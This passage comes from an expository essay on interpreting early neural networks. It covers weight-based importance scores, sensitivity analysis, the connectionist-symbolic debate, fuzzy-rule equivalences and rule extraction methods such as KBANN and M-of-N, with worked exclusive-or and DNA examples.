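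The numbers for x2 are the same, so Garson's measure gives each input 15/30, or 50%, and the weight products give each −100. The two inputs are indeed equally important, but neither score reveals the rule or distinguishes this network from one that computes something quite different. A network with only the hidden unit h1 and the output y = s(5 − 10h1) answers yes when neither input is on. Garson's measure again gives each input 50%, and the weight products are again 10 × (−10) = −100 each, yet the two networks disagree in three of the four possible cases.

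−100 is a reasonable summary for the "neither" network, because each input counts against a yes, but it is wrong half the time for exclusive-or.

### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis changes an input and records what happens to the output, without examining individual weights. One version that Zhang describes averages the change in the output over the whole range of an input. The main problem with this version is the averaging. Zhang instead objects that it ignores the hidden-layer weights, which is hard to follow, since the output depends on every weight in the network.

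Corbett-Clark describes an early example, a diagnostic system that Saito and Nakano published in 1988. They measured a symptom's effect by switching it on while all other symptoms were off, and also by averaging its effect over all the cases. Their results agreed with the relationships that doctors used. In the exclusive-or network, however, the two methods give very different results. Switching x1 on while x2 is off raises the output by 0.985. Switching it on while x2 is on lowers the output by 0.992, so the average effect is about −0.004 and x1 appears irrelevant.

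In work on a network that diagnosed heart attacks, William Baxt plotted histograms of the changes in output across patients instead of averaging them. The histograms had two distinct peaks, which suggests that changing certain inputs had two characteristic effects, depending on the patient's other findings. The exclusive-or network would also produce two peaks, one near +1 and the other near −1. The histogram doesn't show which other input is responsible, but it does show that a single score can't describe an input's effect. Baxt admitted that these relationships often made little clinical sense, but thought they must matter because the network was so accurate.

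The size of the change also matters. Many versions of sensitivity analysis use very small changes, which for continuous inputs means calculating the slope of the output (saliency maps, which came later, apply a similar idea to the pixels of an image). Raising x1 by 0.01 in any of the four on-off cases changes the exclusive-or network's output by less than 0.0001, because the sigmoids are nearly flat there. Someone who tested only small changes would conclude that neither input has much influence, although switching either one always reverses the answer.

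Setiono and Liu used a cruder test, which Zhang also describes. They set all the weights from one input to zero and checked how much accuracy the network lost. Zeroing the weights from x1 makes the exclusive-or network behave as if x1 were always off, so it gets two of the four cases wrong. The same happens with x2. This shows that the network needs both inputs, but again not how it uses them.

Plots can show more about how inputs interact. *Opening the black box of neural networks* (2018), a tutorial for clinicians, explains a method by Sovan Lek that plots the network's output as one input varies across its range. This is repeated with the other inputs held at their minimum, then at their 20th percentile, and so on up to their maximum. For exclusive-or, the curve for x1 would rise when x2 is at its minimum and fall when x2 is at its maximum, so anyone who saw both curves could guess the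 rule.

The tutorial also covers partial dependence plots, which set an input to the same value in every case and average the network's predictions. With equal numbers of the four cases, the average prediction is about 0.50 whether x1 is off or on, so averaging again hides the input's effect. A partial dependence plot of both inputs at once would show the rule, but someone has to decide to plot that pair, which is harder in the sonar network because it has 1,770 pairs of inputs instead of one.

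### Tests of the importance scores

Exclusive-or is an extreme case, and a score that fails on it might still be useful for real data. Researchers who tested Garson's measure came to opposite conclusions. Zhang reports that Nath and colleagues found in experiments that it worked very well under a variety of conditions. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared it with other methods on simulated data, where they knew how important each input was because they had set the relationships themselves. Garson's measure did worst, and the sum of weight products did best.

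Garson's measure may have done poorly because it uses absolute values. Suppose that two hidden units have the same weight to the output, and that an input has a weight of +4 to one and −4 to the other. If both units are working in the steep, nearly straight part of the sigmoid, the two effects roughly cancel and the input has little effect on the output. Adding the weight products correctly gives zero, but Garson's measure counts both paths in full.

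That doesn't make weight products reliable in general, because a simulation can only rank the measures for the kinds of relationship it contains. Weight products should do well when each input consistently pushes the output in one direction. Zhang doesn't say what conditions Nath and colleagues tried, so it is hard to tell whether the two studies contradict each other or just used different kinds of data.

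The 2018 tutorial still teaches Garson's measure. Its example uses artificial patients whose deaths follow a logistic regression model, and Garson's measure ranks the type of surgery first, followed by lactate and age. The tutorial could have checked this ranking against the model's known coefficients, but does not.

Ohno-Machado and Bialek (1998), in *Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs*, compared a similar score with logistic regression on real data. They had 687 samples of breast cells, with grades from one to ten on nine features, and trained a network with five hidden units on 460 of them. It classified the rest very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To score the inputs, they calculated each one's share of the squared weights. They also fitted a logistic regression and removed the features that added nothing significant,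 one at a time. The results for six of the features were:

| Feature | Share of squared weights, average of 30 networks | Share in the final network | Odds ratio per grade in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of cell size | 22% | 34% | removed |
| Bare nuclei | 21% | 17% | 1.40 |
| Single epithelial cell size | 13% | 12% | removed |
| Uniformity of cell shape | 10% | 6% | 1.66 |
| Bland chromatin | 9% | 11% | 1.97 |
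| Mitoses | 5% | 1% | 2.07 |

The two rankings are almost opposite. The regression left out the network's top feature, and mitoses (a measure of cell division) ranked last in the network but had the highest odds ratio in the regression. An independent pathologist considered mitoses particularly important. Ohno-Machado and Bialek concluded that the score was not a good indicator of a feature's importance and gave no insight into the model.

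This is probably too harsh, because the regression doesn't settle which features are important either. Uniformity of cell size predicted cancer better than any other single feature, and each extra grade multiplied the odds by about 4.7. The regression could leave it out because other features carried much the same information. Neither cell size nor cell shape was significant when all nine features were included, but cell shape was significant in the final model, which omitted cell size. The regression therefore measured what a feature adds to the others, while the share of squared weights reflected, very roughly, how heavily the network relied on it. That share could describe the network accurately and still be a poor guide to breast cancer.

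### Why the weights are hard to read

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the exclusive-or network, swapping h1 and h2 along with their weights would leave every output unchanged. NETtalk's 80 hidden units have about 7 × 10^118 possible orders. Training starts from small random weights, which determine each unit's eventual role, so the third hidden unit in one network need not have the same role as the third hidden unit in another.

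The signs of the weights can change as well. A unit that is on when both inputs are off, h3 = s(5 − 10x1 − 10x2), equals 1 − h1 and could replace h1 if the output became y = s(5 − 10h3 − 20h2). The network would give the same answers, but one of the weights leaving x1 would be −10 instead of +10. The two hidden units can appear in either order, and each can have either sign, so this small network has eight versions with identical outputs.

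Garson's measure and the weight products are the same for all eight versions, because both add up over the hidden units and the sign changes cancel or drop out. The clustering of NETtalk's activity is also unaffected, because it depends only on the distances between lists of activity, which stay the same if the units change order or if 1 − h replaces h. But anyone who tries to interpret a single weight has to consider all these versions.

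Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, such as a person's height in inches and in centimeters after scaling to the same range. Only the sum of their weights then affects a hidden unit's output, so weights of 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 15 and −5 all have the same effect. In a network with only these two inputs and one hidden unit, Garson's measure gives 100% and 0%, 50% and 50%, or 75% and 25%, even though all three pairs of weights fit the data equally well.

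If the same measurement is recorded twice, weight decay would favor splitting a weight of 10 into 5 and 5, since 5^2 + 5^2 is only half of 10^2. (Hinton noticed a similar effect among hidden units, where two units sometimes developed nearly the same weights at half the size.) A score based on squared weights is therefore also misleading, because the duplicate halves the measurement's total squared weight. Real inputs are seldom identical, but cell size and cell shape may be similar enough for this to happen to some extent.

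Retraining changes the weights even when the network performs just as well. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting points and found completely different patterns of weights. They could not find units in different networks that had the same function, so the networks did not simply have the same units in a different order. They also changed every weight in a trained network by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. This had little effect on performance, even though the average size of a weight was only 0.8, so the exact value of any one weight can't have meant much. In the breast cancer study, cell shape ranked fourth on average over 30 networks but seventh in the final one.

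The clusters were much more stable. All three NETtalk networks had the same hierarchy of vowels and consonants, apart from some details, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that people should look for stable properties in groups of units. However, these groups do little to explain why NETtalk mispronounced a particular word. Corbett-Clark objects that the analysis gave some insight into the problem but did not explain why the network produced certain outputs. In 1989, Sanger tried to get closer to individual outputs by multiplying each hidden unit's activity on a given input by its weight to an output unit. According to Corbett-Clark, when Sanger applied this to NETtalk, it led only to very general conclusions, such as that redundant output units rely on identical patterns of hidden units.

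## Does a trained network contain rules at all?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could say in words how NETtalk's hidden units grouped letters and sounds, but the description did not tell them exactly what the network would do with a given word. Perhaps they hadn't looked hard enough, or perhaps no exact description in words exists because the network doesn't contain rules. Researchers argued about this in the late 1980s and 1990s, mostly in debates about the human mind. Connectionists modeled thinking with neural networks, and their opponents modeled it as a program that manipulates symbols according to rules. The dispute matters for classifiers too, because someone who extracts rules from a network wants to know whether the network actually contains those rules or whether they are only a convenient approximation of its behavior.

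### Rules as approximations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguishes conscious rule-following, such as a novice applying memorized laws of physics, from an expert's intuition. The symbolic tradition assumed that experts also follow rules, but unconsciously. Smolensky instead hypothesizes that intuition works like a network with distributed representations. Exact laws govern the network's units, but a description in terms of concepts will usually be incomplete, informal or imprecise, much as Newtonian mechanics only approximates quantum mechanics.

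Smolensky describes a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some of its units represent changes in the circuit, and each of the others represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. No single unit stands for Ohm's law. If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always gives the right answer, so an observer might think it had the laws stored inside. But if the question contains contradictory information, the network settles on an answer that satisfies as many constraints as possible, even when that answer violates Ohm's law.

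The example shows that a rule can describe a system's behavior perfectly under good conditions without being one of its parts. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because this network's knowledge was built in. A network trained on examples may not approximate any rule that people would recognize.

Smolensky also discusses a network that did learn, Rumelhart and McClelland's model of how children form the past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly and later switch to "goed", which is puzzling if they had stored "the past tense of go is went" as a rule. In the network, the connections that produce "went" are enough while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. As the network learns more regular verbs, other connections push strongly toward "-ed" and outweigh them. The knowledge that go becomes "went" depends on everything else the network has learned, so nobody could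 isolate it as a separate rule.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the symbolic side, which holds that mental representations are built from parts, as sentences are. Many on that side thought a successful network would just be running a symbolic program on different hardware. Smolensky admitted that this would be a real defeat for his approach, because the exact account would then be the symbolic one. Chater and Oaksford replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn could not account for the attractive properties of networks without giving up the assumption that psychology can ignore the hardware. Even John McCarthy, the best-known advocate of logic in artificial intelligence, considered a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to be worth exploring, in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987).

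Some connectionists accepted a role for symbols. In *Commentary on Anderson and Lebiere*, McClelland, Plaut and colleagues accept that symbolic models can sometimes approximate what emerges from a network. They deny only that the principles of processing and learning belong at the symbolic level.

Whether a trained classifier contains rules probably depends on the network. The exclusive-or network contains "at least one" and "both" in the sense that each has its own hidden unit, but most of NETtalk's hidden units had no such clear role.

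### Minsky's case for a rough model

*Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990) describes a "Problem of Opacity", in which nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its weights. Marvin Minsky allows that an outside system might in principle build an accurate model of the network, but he questions the use of a model that merely duplicates it. He argues that a rough model in concepts the observer already has would be simpler and more useful, even if parts of it were wrong. He suspects that some parts of the brain form such rough models of other parts, and that people therefore seldom have genuine insight into their own minds.

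This is a good argument against treating a copy of the weights as an explanation. It is a weaker argument for tolerating errors, because a rough model that works in ordinary cases may fail exactly where the network makes a mistake.

Minsky did not think that symbols guarantee clarity either. Someone could write the M-of-N rule "at least two of A, B, C and D" as six pairs joined by "or". The longer version is explicit, but it hides the useful idea of counting. Minsky argued that knowledge becomes hard to use whenever its pieces, whether weights or logical terms, are too small or too large to mean anything. In both cases, an intermediate layer of concepts is missing.

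Minsky proposed combining rule-based programs with neural networks. Programmers can repair a rule-based program by adding a rule each time it fails, but as the rules accumulate they interact in unexpected ways. Networks are good at adding up many weak pieces of evidence, but those of 1990 were poor at parsing sentences or searching through alternatives. He therefore wanted systems made of many specialized parts, some of them networks and some symbolic, with managing parts that work from summaries of what the others do. An engineer could perhaps read the summaries, but the networks underneath would stay opaque. Minsky accepted this, and thought it often isn't worth analyzing how a network has added up the evidence.

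Minsky also predicted that opacity would limit learning, because a network that could not break its knowledge into meaningful parts would eventually stop improving on harder problems. But much larger networks have since learned to parse sentences and do many other things he thought would need symbolic machinery, although their designs are less uniform than those he criticized. These networks are still hard to understand, so opacity and limited ability turned out to be separate problems.

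### Is a network that reproduces behavior a theory of it?

Psychologists had a different reason to worry about opacity. Suppose that a network learns to read words aloud and makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argues that such a network is neither a theory of how people read nor a simulation of one, though it may help researchers to develop a theory. Its success might depend on the number of hidden units or some detail of the training procedure that has nothing to do with reading. Until someone finds out which features matter, psychologists can't use the network to explain how people read.

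Christopher Green made a similar complaint in 1998. He treated the units and connections of a connectionist model as its theoretical terms, and found hundreds or thousands of them, most of which corresponded to nothing in particular. He concluded that such models could be serious theories only if they were literal models of the brain.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green was wrong to look for a theory in the model itself, because scientists, not models, put forward theories. The researcher experiments on the network, almost as if it were a laboratory subject, and then states in an article what the network's behavior depends on. Goldsmith's best example is work by Plaut and Shallice on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse both words that look alike and words with related meanings. Hinton and Shallice had earlier damaged a network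 and found that it made both kinds of error. Plaut and Shallice varied the network's architecture, its training procedure and the definition of its task, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. In all the versions, the network's activity settled into stable patterns, one for each familiar meaning, and damage could make it settle into the wrong one.

This answers McCloskey's worry for one model, since varying the details is a way to find out whether they matter. It is also an explanation in words rather than a list of rules or weights. But it explains why networks of this kind make certain errors, and is too general to explain why one network misread one word. Goldsmith admits that connectionists could and should do much more to analyze their networks.

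### An exact translation into fuzzy rules

In 1997, Benítez, Castro and Requena proved that a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer is exactly equivalent to a set of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, the condition "the petal is long" might hold to degree 0.9 for one flower and 0.3 for another.

Half of the proof redescribes the network's hidden units as rules. A hidden unit computes h = s(b + w1x1 + w2x2), which lies between 0 and 1, so h can be read as the degree to which "the weighted sum is large" is true. The output is the sum of the hidden units' values, each multiplied by its outgoing weight. Each hidden unit therefore acts as the rule "if the weighted sum is large, add the outgoing weight to the output", with the amount added scaled by the degree to which the condition is true.

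A condition on a weighted sum is no easier to understand than the hidden unit was. Benítez and colleagues therefore split it into a separate condition for each input, which requires a formula for s(x + y) in terms of s(x) and s(y). Let a = s(x) and b = s(y). Since a = 1/(1 + e^-x), rearranging gives

e^-x = (1 − a)/a

and likewise e^-y = (1 − b)/b. Multiplying the two gives

e^-(x+y) = (1 − a)(1 − b)/(ab)

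Putting this into s(x + y) = 1/(1 + e^-(x+y)), and multiplying the top and bottom by ab, gives

s(x + y) = ab/(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

For example, if x = 2 and y = 1, then a = 0.881 and b = 0.731. The formula gives 0.644/(0.644 + 0.032) = 0.953, which matches s(3). Repeating the step handles any number of inputs.

Benítez and colleagues treat the right-hand side as a new logical connective, the "interactive or", which differs from both "and" and "or". In fuzzy logic, "a and b" is normally no truer than the less true of the two, and "a or b" is at least as true as the truer one. Under the interactive or, 0.881 and 0.731 combine to more than either, but 0.2 and 0.3 combine to about 0.10, which is less than either. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel to 0.5, and combining anything with 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The connective multiplies odds, so the odds of the result are a/(1 − a) times b/(1 − b).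 It treats a and b like two independent pieces of evidence that can support or oppose each other.

### What the translation achieves

The exclusive-or network becomes two rules. The total starts at −5, and the answer is yes if it ends above zero:

| Hidden unit | Condition on x1 | Condition on x2 | Constant | Amount added if fully true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | s(10x1) | s(10x2) | s(−5) = 0.007 | +10 |
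| h2 | s(10x1) | s(10x2) | s(−15) = 0.0000003 | −20 |

When x1 is on and x2 is off, the entries for h1 are 0.99995, 0.5 and 0.007, which combine to 0.993. The entries for h2 combine to 0.007. The total is about 4.8, so the answer is yes, as before.

These rules have perfect fidelity, but I doubt that anyone would recognize exclusive-or in them.

Both rules have the same conditions on x1 and x2, and only the constants distinguish "at least one" from "both". When an input is off, its condition is half true, though most people would expect it to be false.

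The rules are hard to understand mainly because of their conditions, rather than their number. Each output needs one rule per hidden unit, so the breast cancer network, with two hidden units and nine inputs, would become two rules with nine conditions each. The sonar network, with 12 hidden units, would need 12 rules with 60 conditions each. Both sets look fairly comprehensible if we only count the rules, but to apply even one breast cancer rule, a doctor would have to combine nine partial truths with an unfamiliar connective.

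The translation also works for every network of this form, including an untrained one with random weights, so the existence of such rules is not evidence that training has put rules into a network. The rules are also not unique, because replacing h1 with its opposite, as in the previous section, changes the rules without changing any answer.

These rules can set conditions that no input in the data meets. A condition such as s(wx) reaches 0.9 only when wx is about 2.2. If the weight on petal length were 0.2, the petal would have to be longer than about 11 cm, and none of the 150 irises has a petal that long. Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002), in *Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules*, later adapted the rules to the actual range of each input. They also studied the role of the constants and extended the method to networks with more hidden layers.

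Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, proved a different equivalence that needs only an ordinary "and". Their rules cover every combination of large and small sums in the hidden units. For exclusive-or there are four combinations, and the only one that leads to a yes is "h1 large and h2 small", which means "at least one, and not both". These rules are much easier to read, but their number doubles with each hidden unit, so 12 units need 4,096 rules and NETtalk's 80 would need about 10^24. The conditions also still refer to weighted sums, which someone has to interpret. Deleting rules to get a manageable number generally makes the equivalence inexact.

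### Exactness and words

Smolensky wanted an exact account of a trained network and accepted that it would consist of numbers, while Minsky was willing to accept some errors for an account in familiar concepts. The fuzzy rules were meant to be both exact and familiar, but they succeeded more at being exact.

When both inputs to the exclusive-or network are 0.6, the rule "yes when exactly one input is on" doesn't cover the case, and someone who rounded both inputs up to 1 would expect a no. The network answers yes, as both the weights and the fuzzy rules predict. If the inputs are always on or off, the short rule loses no accuracy and is the better explanation. If they are measurements that often fall in between, a person who relies on the short rule will sometimes be wrong about the network. How much precision they should give up for a sentence they can understand depends on how serious those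 mistakes are.

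## How can a trained network be turned into if-then rules?

Most attempts to express a trained network as if-then rules or a decision tree aimed for an approximation that would agree with the network in nearly every case and still be short enough to read. The earliest methods could justify one decision at a time. Later methods tried to describe the whole network, either by translating each of its units into rules or by learning rules from its outputs.

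### A rule for one decision

Stephen Gallant wanted to build expert systems without the slow process of extracting rules from experts. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, describes MACIE, a program that stores its knowledge as a table of integer weights learned from examples. In a patent on the system, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, Gallant codes each fact as +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if not yet known. The zeros matter because users seldom have all the facts at the start. MACIE checks whether the known facts are enough to determine the answer, and prompts the user for another if they aren't.

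One of Gallant's examples has three possible conclusions, and the program picks the one with the highest total:

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight on V1 | Weight on V2 | Weight on V3 | Total when only V2 is known, and is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. Learning V1 can change that lead by at most 1, because V1's weights in the two rows are 3 and 2. Learning V3 can also change it by at most 1, so the program can rule out G2. It can't yet choose between G1 and G3, so it requests the value of V3. G1 wins if V3 is true and G3 wins if V3 is false, whatever the value of V1.

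The same arithmetic can produce a justification. If V3 is true, G1 beats the other two even when nothing is known about V1 and V2, so "if V3, then G1" is a sufficient reason. If V3 is false, G3 wins only because V2 is true (with both false, G2 would win), so the reason has to be "if V2 and not V3, then G3". Gallant found it amusing that the system justified its conclusions with if-then rules though its knowledge base contained none.

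Gallant's larger example is an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses, including that everything is working. The network was right about 81% of the time on noisy cases, compared with 51% for always giving the most common diagnosis. It would diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other readings fit the pattern. An operator would probably reject that diagnosis without a list of the readings that led to it.

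Neither of these networks has hidden units, so checking a rule is easy. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, explain how Gallant later handled networks that have them. His method fixes the inputs in a candidate rule and lets the rest take any allowed value. It then calculates the range of values each hidden unit could have, and uses those ranges to calculate the range of the output. If the whole output range falls on one side of the threshold, the rule is valid.

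This test can reject a true rule, though it never accepts a false one. Suppose that one hidden unit is on when x is on, another is on when x is off, and the network answers yes if either unit is on, so it always answers yes. The test considers each hidden unit separately. Since either can be off, it allows for both being off at once, which never happens. It would therefore reject the rule "always yes" and accept only longer rules that mention x.

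### Searching through combinations

In *Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model*, Saito and Nakano (1988) trained the diagnostic network mentioned earlier on 300 patients and found that it did almost as well as a symbolic expert system. They measured the effects of single symptoms, but also extracted rules from the network and proposed using them to confirm diagnoses.

One method is to look for combinations of symptoms that lead the network to a particular diagnosis, without trying to interpret the hidden units. This is difficult because there are so many combinations. A rule can require a symptom to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so n symptoms allow 3^n possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 symptoms.

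Saito and Nakano limited the search by considering only combinations that occurred among the training patients and by capping the number of conditions in a rule. With 20 symptoms and at most four conditions, there are only 87,441 candidates. However, the search will miss any rule that needs more than four conditions. The cap doesn't guarantee a short list either. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that Saito and Nakano still extracted more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs.

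Searching one unit at a time is easier, as an example from Craven and Shavlik shows. A unit has five on-off inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it comes on if the weighted sum minus 9 is above zero. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit toward being on, so no rule for "on" needs to require that this input is off, or that an input with a negative weight is on. Each input therefore has two options instead of three, which leaves 2^5 = 32 candidate rules instead of 3^5 = 243.

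To test a candidate, assume the worst about every input it leaves out. "x1 and x2" gives 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, but x5 could be on and bring the total down to −3, so the rule fails. "x1 and x2 and not x5" guarantees a total of at least 1, so it holds. The complete search finds three rules that hold and cannot be shortened:

- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

This is still exponential. Twenty inputs give about a million candidates for each unit, and one of the networks discussed below has 228 inputs.

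The three rules also make it hard to see that the unit simply requires x1 and at least two of the other three conditions. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik repeatedly found patterns like this in the rules their own search program produced, and based a method on them.

### Putting rules in and getting rules out

Towell and Shavlik started with a network built from people's existing rules for a problem, rather than an ordinary network. The rules could be incomplete or partly wrong. A program called KBANN turns each term in the rules into a unit. If the rules say that A follows from B and C, KBANN puts heavy weights on the connections from the units for B and C to the unit for A. It also adds light connections from other units, so that training can bring in evidence the rules left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

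Back-propagation then adjusts the weights on real examples. As Hinton had suggested, Towell and Shavlik applied a gentle weight decay to make the trained network easier to interpret. The last stage extracts the corrected rules. For example, a unit might have four on-off inputs, A, B, C and D, with weights 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 0.2, and a bias (the constant added to the weighted sum) of −5.

1. **Group similar weights.** The method keeps merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. A, B and C end up together and D is on its own.
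2. **Average each group.** A, B and C now each have a weight of 3.0.
3. **Drop groups that cannot matter.** With one of A, B and C on, the total is −2.0, or −1.8 if D is on as well. With two of them on it is 1.0 or 1.2. D never changes whether the total is above zero, so it goes.
4. **Refit the biases.** The earlier steps may have changed when units come on. The method freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, using a steeper sigmoid so that every unit behaves almost like a switch. Suppose that this one stays at −5.
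5. **Write the unit as a rule.** It is on if 3.0 × (the number of A, B and C that are on) is more than 5.
6. **Simplify.** One input gives 3 and two give 6, so the rule is "at least 2 of A, B and C".

Ordinary if-then rules would need three lines to express "at least two of A, B and C": A and B, A and C, B and C. Averaging the weights makes the search manageable because once A, B and C have the same weight, the program only has to count how many of them are on, regardless of which.

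The third step is often less clear-cut than it is here. When arithmetic alone can't eliminate a group, the program sets the group's contribution to zero for each training example in turn. If this never changes whether the unit is on or off, the program drops the group. The resulting rule may be wrong about cases unlike the training examples.

The sixth step doesn't always produce something readable either. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit is on if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, is more than 10. The program rewrites this as three rules, which turn the unit on if any of these are true: at least two of the first group, at least one of the first and two of the second, or all of X, Y and Z. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the program leaves it as a weighted sum.

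### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, in sequences of 57 nucleotides. The network had 228 inputs, one for each of the four possible nucleotides at each position. They used 106 examples, half of them promoters, and 14 rules from the biological literature, which were so strict that they recognized none of the promoters. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. They used 1,000 examples and 21 rules based on textbooks.

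For comparison, they also extracted rules from the same networks by searching for combinations of inputs, much as in the five-input example.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original rules | 50% | 61% |
| Fidelity of the M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Agreement when the network is right | 98% | 95% |
| Agreement when the network is wrong | 10% | 31% |
| Fidelity of the rules found by search | 87% | 86% |
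| Number of rules found by search | 322 | 364 |

(Overall agreement should lie between the two figures below it, so at least one of the M-of-N figures for promoters must be slightly off.)

The M-of-N rules were about as accurate on test cases as the networks they came from. On promoters they were significantly more accurate than rules from three purely symbolic methods, including the standard decision tree program C4.5, but C4.5 did just as well on splice junctions.

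The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look because Towell and Shavlik measured them on the training examples, where networks and rules both perform best. The rules also usually did not repeat a network's mistakes, so they are little help in explaining those mistakes.

For some purposes this is an advantage. On splice junctions, the extracted rules did slightly better on test cases than the network itself. Towell and Shavlik think this is because dropping small weights removes some of what the network had picked up by chance from the training set. If they are right, the rules did better partly because they were not faithful to the network. Towell and Shavlik's best evidence is from the promoters. In earlier tests the rules had beaten the networks there too, but the lead disappeared when they changed the training to reduce this kind of overfitting.

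Nine rules, which fit on half a page, were extracted from a promoter network that was trained on all the examples and has about 3,000 connections. Under one of the simplest rules, a certain region is present if at least three of five particular nucleotides are in place, whereas the original rules required every nucleotide to match. The network also learned to disregard the original rules about the twist of the DNA helix. A symbolic method that corrected the original rules directly dropped the same ones, so this probably reflects the data and not a quirk of the extraction. A biologist might want to know this even with no interest in neural networks.

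Other rules were still weighted sums. One adds 5.1 for each match with a first pattern and 3.1 for each match with a second, subtracts 1.9 for each match with a third and 3.1 for each match with a fourth, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik call their rules "somewhat murky", though much clearer than the network, and point out that biologists already used similar tables of weights.

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, doubted that such a rule is really symbolic. They preferred the single M-of-N rule closest to each unit's weights, even if it fit less well. A unit with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible M-of-N rules, but they showed that if the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, the program has to compare the weights with only 110 of them. On promoters, their method gave one rule, of the form "at least five of these nucleotides",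 which was right about 88% of the time. They put Towell and Shavlik's accuracy at 93% to 96%, so a reader who chose the single rule over several weighted sums would lose five to eight percentage points of accuracy.

They also extracted rules for breast cancer from a network trained on the usual nine cell features. The rules classify a tumor as malignant if it has at least four of eight findings, such as thickness above 3 and mitoses above 1, and at least three of a second set of six, which mostly have higher cutoffs. The rules were right 95.2% of the time and the network 95.8%. A doctor could apply these rules by counting, which was not true of the fuzzy rules in the previous section.

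### When units are not switches

Towell and Shavlik's method depends on each unit being either almost fully on or almost fully off. The unit with weights of about 3 doesn't always meet this condition. With an ordinary sigmoid, A and B together give a total of 1.0 and an output of 0.73, while all three inputs give a total of 4.0 and an output of 0.98. The extracted rule treats both outputs as "on".

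Suppose that this output, h, goes to a second unit that outputs yes when 10h − 8 is above zero. With two inputs on, 10h − 8 is about −0.7, so the output is no. With three on, it is about 1.8, so the output is yes. The network therefore requires all three of A, B and C, while the rules require only two, and they disagree in six of the 16 possible cases. Refitting the biases could fix this, since with a bias of −7.5 the unit that produces h would turn on only when all three inputs are on. But if another part of the network depends on the difference between one input and two, no single threshold is right for both.

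Some researchers tried to prevent the problem during training. Corbett-Clark describes a 1993 method by Blasig that pushes as many weights as possible to zero and drives the hidden units toward on or off, so that a short set of rules fits the finished network well. Like other methods that constrain training, it can't be applied to a network that is already trained. Alexander and Mozer instead offer a way to detect the problem. If the rule that best fits a unit corresponds to small weights, the unit is probably working in the middle of its sigmoid, between off and on, and people should not trust a rule that treats it as a switch.

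The method also relies on units keeping their meanings during training. A unit that began as "minus 35", the name of a region in a promoter, keeps that name after training, and the rule extracted from it has the same name. If training has turned the unit into a detector of something else, the rule may predict its activity correctly, but the name will mislead readers. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined. They expected larger shifts when the original rules lacked a concept that the problem required, because the network would then have to use an existing unit to represent it.

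Bad rules can also stop the network from learning. Towell and Shavlik tested this with an artificial problem in which a case belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. They damaged the correct rule in 15 ways and built networks from the damaged versions. In seven of the 15, the network could not learn its training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of all the cases, so in these seven cases starting from a damaged rule was worse than starting with no rule. Whenever the networks learned the problem, extraction recovered the correct rule, which is that at least two of the six conditions hold, but not three.

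Most people with a trained network did not build it from rules. Towell and Shavlik state in their first paper on the method, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), that networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. There is no reason to expect the weights of such a network to fall into neat groups, and its hidden units have no names. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun makes a more basic objection to extracting rules unit by unit. If the network spreads each concept over many units, as NETtalk did, no single unit corresponds to anything a rule could describe. Thrun also points out that requiring people to build networks suited to rule extraction would exclude most of the networks in use.

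Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), extended the M-of-N method to ordinary networks by adding a term to training that pulls the weights into groups. Someone still has to work out what each hidden unit means, which turned out to be harder than dealing with the weights.

### Pruning before extracting

Rudy Setiono tried to make the network small enough that its rules would have to be short. Earlier, in *NeuroRule* (1995), Lu, Setiono and Liu had presented rule extraction as a way to make networks useful for finding patterns in large databases. They noted that people avoided networks for this work partly because there were no explicit rules to verify.

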